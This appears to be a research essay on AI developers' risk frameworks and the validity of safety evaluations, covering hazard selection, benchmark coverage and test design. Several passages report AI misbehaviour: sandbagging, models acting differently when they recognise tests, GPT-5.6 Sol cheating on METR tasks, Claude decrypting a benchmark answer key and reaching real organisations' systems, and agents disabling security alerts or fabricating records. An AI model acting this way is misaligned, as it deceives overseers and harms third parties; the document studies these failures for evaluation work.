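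Plausibility, severity, novelty and irreversibility are properties of the danger, but the second criterion, measurability, depends on the state of the science and on how much effort anyone has put into building a test. If two hazards are equally likely and equally deadly, but researchers have a good test for only one of them, OpenAI's criteria allow it to track only that one.

### Autonomy and immature methods

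OpenAI's treatment of self-replicating models shows how a hazard's category affects the response to it. In the 2023 framework, a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction counted as "Critical" for autonomy, and OpenAI could not develop it further until it had reduced the risk. In 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to the research categories because its account of the threat was not yet mature enough. If a model now shows this ability, OpenAI's listed response is to revise the framework to make autonomous replication a tracked category.

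thezvi disputes that the field was so immature. He points to RepliBench, a benchmark for the skills involved in autonomous replication that was new when he wrote, and to a report on it that in his view showed models were close to having this ability. He also thinks that a developer cannot protect itself by defending only against dangers it can describe in detail. RepliBench does not settle the matter, since a benchmark can exist without closely tracking the harm. But its appearance suggests that "measurable" is partly a judgement about which measurements are good enough.

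Cohere went further and rejected autonomy risks altogether. Stelling and colleagues quote its explanation that studies of these risks are limited in their "methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack clear accounts of the threat. This is a good reason to be unsure how large the risk is, but not to think it is small. If Cohere's models are too weak to act on their own for long, saying so would have been a better argument. Others could test that claim, and it would no longer hold once the models improved.

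The case for requiring measurability is serious. If a company promises to stop when a model becomes "too autonomous", but nobody can say what test result would count, the company can always say that the moment has not arrived. A framework full of such promises would look stricter than it is, and a bad test might be worse than none if people trusted it. OpenAI also argues that focusing on a few capabilities lets it give the most severe risks enough attention.

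This argument shows that OpenAI should not invent a threshold it cannot measure. But a company can make other promises that outsiders could check, such as to publish a test by a set date, or not to let a model run unsupervised for more than an hour until a test exists. OpenAI does something similar for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test), which is also a research category. If OpenAI cannot overcome the problem, it plans to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

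Without promises of this kind, the criterion gives companies a reason not to build good tests for new hazards, because a company that builds one must then meet it. There is no evidence that OpenAI has delayed a test for this reason. But the research categories have no deadlines, so an outsider could not tell whether a test was being deliberately delayed or was scientifically hard to develop.

OpenAI later described levels of danger even though the methods were immature. Its legal framework has three tiers for loss of control, which cover autonomy and deception. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the part on self-improvement. The tiers may change, but they still help outsiders notice if a model seems to fit one.

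### Persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI also had four levels for persuasion. At the lowest, a model was about as persuasive as a poor article. At "Medium", it matched typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, and at "High", it matched someone able to change opinion across a country. A "Critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and did not make it a research category. It explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle the risk by other means, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

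OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. It may be measurability. Asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model is easy, but showing that a shift of a few points would lead to a catastrophe is much harder. thezvi thinks the only technical ground for excluding persuasion is the last criterion, since a society can usually correct a false belief over time. But he argues that strong persuasion might be irremediable too, because the people it had persuaded would not want to undo it. His argument is convincing for a model at the old "Critical" level, but much less so for one that writes ordinary propaganda, which journalists and rival campaigners can answer.

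Whether a framework covers persuasion also depends on how the company draws its categories. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, one of which is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, and it files this one under cybersecurity. Scams work by persuading people, so Meta's framework covers part of the hazard without a persuasion category. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation directly.

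In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back into its documents under the name "harmful manipulation". The European code of practice requires signatories to assess this risk, and the legal framework defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Unlike the other three categories, it has no tiers. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

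Monitoring can reveal a propaganda campaign that runs across many accounts for weeks, which a test of one conversation would miss, but only after the campaign has begun. OpenAI also says that it consults its tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, but it has no tiers for manipulation and has not said how persuasive a model would have to be for the company to withhold it. OpenAI wrote four levels in 2023 and published exploratory tiers for loss of control in 2026, so the newness of the subject does not fully explain why manipulation has none.

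### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI gives a different reason for leaving nuclear and radiological weapons off its tracked list. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is secret, so OpenAI says nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A company without that knowledge cannot tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct. OpenAI also mentions physical obstacles, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment.

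Secrecy limits who can measure the risk, but the physical obstacles reduce the risk itself, which is a reasonable argument for giving nuclear weapons a lower priority than biological ones. The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, such as a conventional bomb that scatters radioactive material, because they need no fissile material. OpenAI acknowledges that these are a distinct risk but offers no separate argument for them.

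Secrecy alone would be a weak reason to leave nuclear and radiological risks off the list, because a government laboratory with the necessary clearances could test a model and tell the developer only whether it had passed. OpenAI says it will consult national security officials about how to assess the risk and will give priority to nuclear research because the harm could be especially severe. It also says it already trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Cohere rejected nuclear and radiological risks on the same grounds that it rejected autonomy.

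### What a credible search would contain

A credible search for hazards would use several methods, since each misses different ones. A developer could check its model against published lists, apply guide words to each new kind of deployment, and build fault trees for the worst outcomes. It would also need outsiders for open-ended red teaming, including experts in fraud, medicine or elections who know nothing about AI. They should work with the tools and permissions that users will have, because a red team limited to a chat window would miss hazards that depend on that access, such as a shared password.

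The search for hazards would have to continue after release, with someone reading usage logs for behaviour that fits no existing category. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies scores of 10% or less for monitoring new risks after deployment. A named person should have to respond to each finding by a deadline, either by building a risk model for it or by explaining why it does not need one. None of the twelve companies commits to using red-teaming results in its risk models.

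Ziosi and colleagues want a risk register to document how a company identified each risk, what it assumed, and how the entry changed over time. Developers should also keep this record for the hazards they reject. An entry for persuasion, for example, could state which criterion persuasion failed, what evidence would reverse the decision, and when it will next be reviewed. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% in the review of company policies for explaining what they leave out, and Anthropic has since rewritten the May 2025 policy that the review covered.

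It is hard to know whether a search for hazards is any good, because finding nothing could mean there was nothing to find. A developer could check by adapting the trick that Murray and colleagues used on their cybersecurity reviewer. It could secretly train a copy of its model to do something dangerous that fits no existing category, give the copy to the red team, and see whether the team notices the danger.

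## What makes an indicator match the worry?

Once a developer finds a hazard and builds a risk model for it, the developer has to choose risk indicators. How much the developer can learn about the danger from these indicators depends on their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. For example, they consider GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics but a less clear test of logical reasoning, which its designers also wanted to test. The problems also require reading comprehension, and models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because they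 saw some of the original problems in training.

Safety claims are usually broad. "This model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack" covers far more than any set of hacking puzzles.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two hacking benchmarks rank ten models in quite different orders, at least one probably doesn't measure hacking ability. If an honesty benchmark ranks models in the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it may only measure how capable the models are. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite evidence that many safety benchmarks have this problem. A developer could then present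 an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out companies' private tests, which could be better or worse.

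### Five conditions for a good indicator

A good indicator stands for a named step in a risk model. In the earlier example of a four-stage cyberattack, a test that requires the model to break into a practice network could stand for the first stage, but a quiz on security terms would not stand for any stage. A reader can check this by trying to complete a sentence such as "if the score rises from 40% to 60%, the chance of getting through stage one rises from 10% to about...". If the developer can't supply even a rough number, it has not connected the score to the risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a similar item in its checklist for designers, which is to explain how their proxies relate to safety in the real world.

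The indicator must also rise and fall with the danger. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular format, so a model may appear more capable when it has only become better at the format. The danger can also rise without changing the score if new tools make a model more useful to attackers but the test is run without them. Evaluators can check for these problems by running the test on an old model, a current model, and the current model with better tools. If an attacker would clearly prefer the last of these, it should get the highest score.

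An indicator needs at least one possible value that would change a decision. Stelling and colleagues found a framework that discusses public benchmarks as sources of early warning, including one for hazardous knowledge and two for biased language, but sets no numerical threshold for any risk. They gave it 0% on that criterion. A developer can avoid this by writing down, before the test, what it will do if the score is 20%, 50% or 90%. If it would do the same thing at every score, the test may be useful research, but it isn't an indicator.

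An indicator already at its ceiling can't give a warning. If today's model solves 97% of the tasks, a far more dangerous successor can score at most three points higher. The developer would know that the new model can do the hardest task in the set, but not how much more it can do. An old test still has one use, which is to show when a new model fails tasks that its predecessor solved. The developer should then ask whether the new model is underperforming on purpose.

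Lastly, the tester must try as hard as an attacker would to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than its later users will. For example, if a model solves a task 5% of the time, a tester who runs it once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success. A tester who counts refusals as failures can also underestimate what the model can do, because a refusal is the result of a safeguard that someone who steals the model's weights may be able to remove with further training.

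### How close is the evidence to the harm?

Some kinds of evidence require fewer assumptions than others. For the cyberattack example, the ranking runs from the most distant evidence to the closest:

| Evidence | Example | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model answers multiple-choice questions about network security | Knowing how an attack works is different from carrying it out |
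| Short tasks | The model finds the flaw in a page of code | A real attack links many such steps |
| Long agentic tasks | The model spends hours breaking into a practice network by itself | The network may have no defenders, and real attackers may work alongside the model |
| Trials with people | Volunteers attempt the break-in, half of them with the model's help | Volunteers may have less skill, time or motivation than criminals |
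| Monitoring of real use | The developer finds accounts that use the model to plan break-ins | Careful criminals hide their purpose or use a stolen copy |
| Incidents | Investigators learn that a gang used the model in an attack | The harm has already happened, and victims may not report it |

Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift directly, because they compare success with and without the model. But they need many participants. In the cyberattack example, a rise from 10% to 15% at every stage was already dangerous. A developer would need almost 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise in a single stage at the usual standard of statistical significance. A trial with 30 people in each group would probably miss it, and the developer might mistake that result for evidence of safety.

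Such trials are also slow and expensive, and Ziosi and colleagues note that some carry security risks. Evaluations with representative numbers of participants therefore remain uncommon. Evidence from real use is scarce because developers disclose limited information, although some publish anonymous statistics about how people use their models.

A sensible developer would use cheap tests often and save trials with people for models it can't clear with those tests. It can then use the trial results to check the cheap tests. If two models have the same benchmark score but one helps volunteers much more than the other, the developer needs a different benchmark.

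### What a rule-out test can show

A rule-out test can show that a model is below a threshold, but not that the model is above it. Suppose an attack is possible only if the model can write a certain kind of malware. A model that can't write the malware doesn't pose that danger, but a model that can write it may still fail at other stages of the attack.

METR used a measurement in roughly this way in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This measure is called the 50% time horizon. METR considered the result in line with the existing trend. That finding, together with the absence of any risky change in the model's design or training, supported METR's view that the model posed little risk of automating AI research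 or of copying itself and operating beyond anyone's control.

Some invented numbers show how much a rule-out test can achieve. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Its test flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. For 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
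| Flagged | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| Cleared | 20 | 560 | 3.4% |

If the test clears the model, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 3.4%. If the test flags it, the probability rises to 43%, so the model is still probably safe. A flag is a reason to collect closer evidence or to add safeguards as a precaution. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

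Whether 3.4% is low enough depends on the harm. It would be fine for a model that might write rude emails, but hardly for one that might help start an epidemic. The figure also depends on how likely the developer thought it was that the model was dangerous before testing it. If the developer had started at 50%, a model that passed the same test would still have a 12.5% chance of being dangerous. Developers have reason to start with a higher estimate for each more capable model, so a test that was reassuring last year may not be today, even if it works just as well.

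The weakest number in the example is probably the 90%. To measure it, a developer would need a large collection of models that it already knew to be dangerous, and nobody has one. A developer could estimate it by planting a dangerous ability in a few models, as in the suggested check on red teams, but the estimate might not hold for models that acquired the ability another way.

### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

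A score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do, because solving a task without cheating shows that the model has the ability, while failing doesn't prove that it lacks it. A test meant to rule out a capability needs an upper bound. If the model succeeded 20% of the time in testing, the developer can't conclude that nobody will get it to succeed more than 30% of the time without a separate argument about how hard the developer tried to get the model to succeed.

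The European code of practice requires developers to include a safety margin when they compare risks with their criteria, partly to account for under-elicitation. Testers can also avoid overstating their results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends that they report an "observed rate" and use "probability" only for estimates they have calibrated.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, makes the problem worse because more effort by the tester may not solve it. A better prompt may help an ordinary model succeed, but a sandbagging model could still fail. Eriksson and colleagues report that researchers have shown developers can program models to underperform on tests, though this shows only that the behaviour is possible. Testers could check for sandbagging by training the model briefly on a few similar tasks. If its score rises far more than so little training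 could explain, it probably already had the ability.

A score can also be too high, because the answers were in the training data or because the model cheated. The developer then can't even treat the score as a lower bound on the model's capability.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the invented example, suppose some dangerous models recognise the test and behave harmlessly, so that the test flags only 50% of dangerous models instead of 90%. It would clear 100 dangerous models along with the 560 safe ones, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous would rise from 3.4% to 15%. If detection fell to 30%, the test would flag dangerous and safe models equally often, so its result would not help distinguish them. The developer might not notice either change, because a cleared model would show the same passing result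 as before.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the record came from a benchmark or a live product. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

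These figures measure what models can recognise when asked. Models may not make this judgement while working on a task, so Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted. It is an upper limit only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The real records came from public sources, so they may differ from a company's own traffic.

Developers often check whether a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks to be extremely rare in its tests, but treated the count as a lower bound because a model can be aware without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a gap between internal signs of awareness and written ones in six models with public weights. A simple classifier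 that read the models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, and the prompts that produced the most test-like internal activity were barely more likely to produce a remark about testing. The classifier may partly have picked up differences in topic and style, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from ordinary conversations.

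Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and measured how often the models still took them. They also edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove passages about being in a test. According to a summary by Heidari and colleagues, reasoning about being in a test made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement after training may therefore have come from models realising they were in a test, and may not carry over to real use.

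Findings from 2026 differ on how general this effect is. Heidari and colleagues describe one study in which adding such passages had little influence on open-weight models' benchmark answers, and another in which awareness of being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests. The difference may depend on the type of test. A model that thinks it is being tested has an obvious reason to hide rule-breaking, but usually no reason to get a maths problem wrong. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt tests of propensity than tests of capability, and it doesn't show whether the fall from 90% to 50% in the example is realistic.

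A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its capability score. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require difficult web searches. On two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find the answer by ordinary searching, worked out which benchmark it was taking, and decrypted the answer key. It tried this 16 more times without success.

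At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The model remarked so often on being in a test that the evaluator decided it could not trust its own results. That decision was probably right, but it left the developer without the evidence it had asked for.

Researchers are working on ways to evaluate models that can recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it would with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents a model trained to recognise tests without mentioning them, which researchers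 can use to check whether methods for detecting such awareness work.

### One set of runs, three results

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much an indicator can depend on a scoring rule. METR gave the model its usual set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. The set has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

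METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR used for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The same runs gave three different results:

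| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated has a defect. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

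If a framework required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. A developer that chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the stronger safeguards applied.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be correct, but it rests on evidence from outside METR's own test: the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to concern confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it.

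The cheating was itself evidence about the model's propensities. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported other misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR added that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A count of visible misbehaviour therefore fails the condition that an indicator should move with the danger, unless the developer can otherwise tell a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour better.

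## Why do benchmarks miss actual problems?

Finding an indicator that meets these conditions takes work, and a team can avoid most of it by picking an existing benchmark. For example, it might run the model on a well-known test with "safety" in its description, report a score of 87%, and record the risk as assessed. Because the team has not asked what is going wrong with the model or what could go wrong, it cannot know whether the score is related to either.

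Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) begins with recent incidents in which models pursued their goals so persistently that they caused harm. But the public safety index it introduces measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model that regularly breaks into servers to finish harmless tasks could still get a perfect score, because none of the requests it received were harmful.

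Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests two questions for any safety evaluation: what did the testers measure, and what claims does that support? Here the testers measured refusals, so their results support claims about refusals. Artificial Analysis calls the index a first step, and refusals are worth measuring. But a buyer could easily assume that a "safety index" also covers the incidents.

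### Why teams start with the benchmark

Benchmarks probably miss actual problems mainly because teams choose tests that take little time. A team can often run a public benchmark in an afternoon, while a risk model and a trial with volunteers may take months. The benchmark also produces a single number that anyone can compare with a competitor's.

Researchers and marketing departments both have reasons to prefer benchmarks to studies of actual problems. Researchers who publish a benchmark get citations when others use it, but to study how one company's agent deleted the wrong files, they would need records that the company may not release. A company can advertise the highest score in the industry, but it would struggle to advertise four problems that its staff found in 5,000 transcripts.

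The EU's AI Act also creates demand for tests, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess "systemic" risks, meaning severe harms that could spread across society. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law names a loose set of risks but not the tests that would give meaningful evidence about them. A company may therefore try to comply by using whatever benchmarks it already runs.

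Adding more benchmarks of the same kind provides less new information than their number suggests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 language models' results on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A company that reports all eight scores is therefore reporting closer to three separate measurements. If it fears that its model will copy itself to another server, adding a ninth benchmark that measures refusals won't help it assess that risk.

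### What the popular benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well popular benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that the European code of practice lists as relevant to systemic risk. They identified the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google commonly use from the companies' public documentation. They left out tests of pure coding or mathematical accuracy, chose five of the others, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions.

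The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. About 59% come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. Labelling so many questions by hand was impractical, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model. Experts first labelled 597 questions with every capability and propensity that each one tests. Three models then labelled the same questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all the questions.

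| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
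| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

On average, a benchmark devoted 61.6% of its relevant questions to hallucination and 31.2% to reliability. A question can count towards both.

Many of the questions in the top rows test these problems only incidentally. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, which count because a model that gets a fact wrong has stated something false. Another 813 questions count towards misalignment with human intent, but most of them test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still ignore its user's instructions.

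Some of the judge's labels also look doubtful. It assigned 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to hallucination, and the same number to the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, even though the questions are mostly academic.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the capabilities and propensities under the code's four main risks. They found that benchmark coverage was 88.2% for harmful manipulation but only 0.4% for loss of control. The 88.2% depends on treating hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. Only 0.3% of the questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone. A regulator who relied on the 88.2% figure would make much the same mistake the researchers warn about.

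The zeros are more believable, because exam questions and quizzes about stereotypes could hardly test whether a model evades oversight. The experts' check on the judge adds little support. Only 31 questions in the whole collection are about hacking, so a sample of 597 probably contained none, and the experts' labels are weak evidence of how well the judge recognises rare categories.

These zeros come from a few public benchmarks, most of which test general knowledge or reasoning, so they do not show that developers never test for these dangers. The survey behind the study found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the final six benchmarks did not include them. Leaving out coding benchmarks may also have lowered the count for AI research, which involves a lot of programming.

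Developers also have their own tests of dangerous capabilities, and some bring in outside testers such as METR. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that confidential tests are not part of any standard public accounting. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but a company with a good confidential test may still understand its risk, even if outsiders can't check.

### A dashboard organised by risk

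In September 2026, Emmerson and colleagues looked for benchmarks relevant to each of the four risks in the code. They linked each benchmark to specific harms, and those harms to the four risks. Their public dashboard grades 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks.

Some public tests exist for all four risks, including loss of control, although the popular benchmarks in the earlier study contained almost no such tests. Coverage is uneven, and Emmerson and colleagues warn that some harms may be weakly represented or missing.

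A model may have seen public questions during training, so they also run each item in its original form but leave that result out of the final score. The score comes from four altered versions, which change things like the wording or framing, and a simulated job in which the model sees documents, an earlier conversation and some pressure to finish the task. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered items preserved the original harm, so about one in six may have tested something else.

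Users can switch between a model's average result and its worst one. Suppose a model responds safely to four versions of a request and unsafely to the fifth. Its average is 80%, but its worst case is 0%. The worst case is more relevant if an attacker can keep rephrasing the request until one version works. Across the 18 models, scores fell by 14 to 37 points when only the worst result counted. Some of the fall is automatic, because the lowest of five noisy scores can't be higher than their average.

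The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. The combined score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is the capability score and w is the weight on capability. Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, while model B has 60 and 30. A leads by 80 to 60 when w is 0, but B leads by about 65 to 63 when w is 0.5.

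The capability score comes from a general index of model intelligence, so a model with unusual knowledge of viruses would look no more dangerous than an equally ranked model without it. A developer also couldn't put the final grade into a risk model, because a "B+" is neither a probability nor an amount of harm.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The survey was small and self-reported, but it suggests that even a careful display can leave readers unsure of a score's limits.

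### Opening the items and the logs

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, shows why people need to inspect the items behind a score. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

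OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A model could lose points for a correct solution to one problem and gain them for a memorized answer to another, and nobody could separate these errors by looking at the total score.

Sometimes the questions are fine, but the test doesn't run the way the evaluator thinks it does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Screening software looked for prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and the prompts it flagged never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and only a separate log showed the switch. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could have published a score for Fable 5 that partly belonged to another model, on the subjects that safety frameworks are meant to cover.

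A score for hacking skill would not normally record whether the model attacked the practice target or somebody else's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review the company began after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems from a test. In the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

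### Starting from the problem

A team can instead decide what it is worried about before designing the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends this order for cybersecurity, starting with a threat model. The same approach works for problems that people have already seen.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A team that started with a list of public benchmarks probably wouldn't have thought to test for this. After learning of the incident, the team could write fifty tasks in which interpreting an instruction too broadly would disable a safeguard, and run them on every new model. OpenAI says it often builds fixed tests from known failures.

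Reading transcripts is one of the easiest ways to find problems that benchmarks miss, and Anthropic advises testers to inspect a sample by hand. At least part of the sample should be random, because a team that reads only what its monitoring software flags will mostly find problems the software can already detect.

If the team reads 3,000 random conversations and finds no example of a problem, it can be about 95% confident that the problem occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, provided it would have recognised an example. Like a small red team, it would probably miss a much rarer problem.

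Software can examine far more conversations than people can. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude judges the safety of each conversation right after responding. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. At the stated false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 100,000 harmless conversations for every 10 million, so a company needs a way to decide which flagged conversations people should read first.

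Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The percentages alone wouldn't have shown this, because they compare the method with another classifier and so leave out anything that classifier missed. The discovery is good evidence that sampling real use can find problems that existing tests do not.

OpenAI also turns past conversations with real users into tests by removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. When a task requires tools, another model simulates the tools' responses. The tests compare models on work that people wanted done, though mistakes in the simulated responses may reveal that the setting is artificial.

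Logs seldom show what happens after the user closes the window, so developers also need field studies. For instance, researchers could spend a month with the IT departments of ten companies that use the same agent and record each time it exceeded its permissions, who noticed, and how much damage it did. They could also record near misses, such as an employee stopping a deletion in time. A developer's observations of its own staff are a poor substitute. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal use reflects its researchers' habits and may not represent other workplaces.

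Some failures are too rare or too dangerous for a developer to wait for. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for them, and the agents adjust each scenario after seeing how the model responded. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These results show that such failures can happen, but not how often they will.

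On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic similarly warns about failure rates from its own deliberate searches. If one model fails in 5% of scenarios and another in 1%, Anthropic may simply not have found the setup most likely to make the second model fail.

### Single prompts and refusal rates

A team can choose the right problem and still measure it badly. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. The paper defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be.

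Refusal rates alone are a poor measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts only refusals, but it would fail people who need support. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports that Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. The suicide example is convincing even though Anthropic, which sells an assistant, has a commercial reason to discourage needless refusals.

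Benchmarks that test single prompts miss harm that develops over a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* relays Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless even though the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people.

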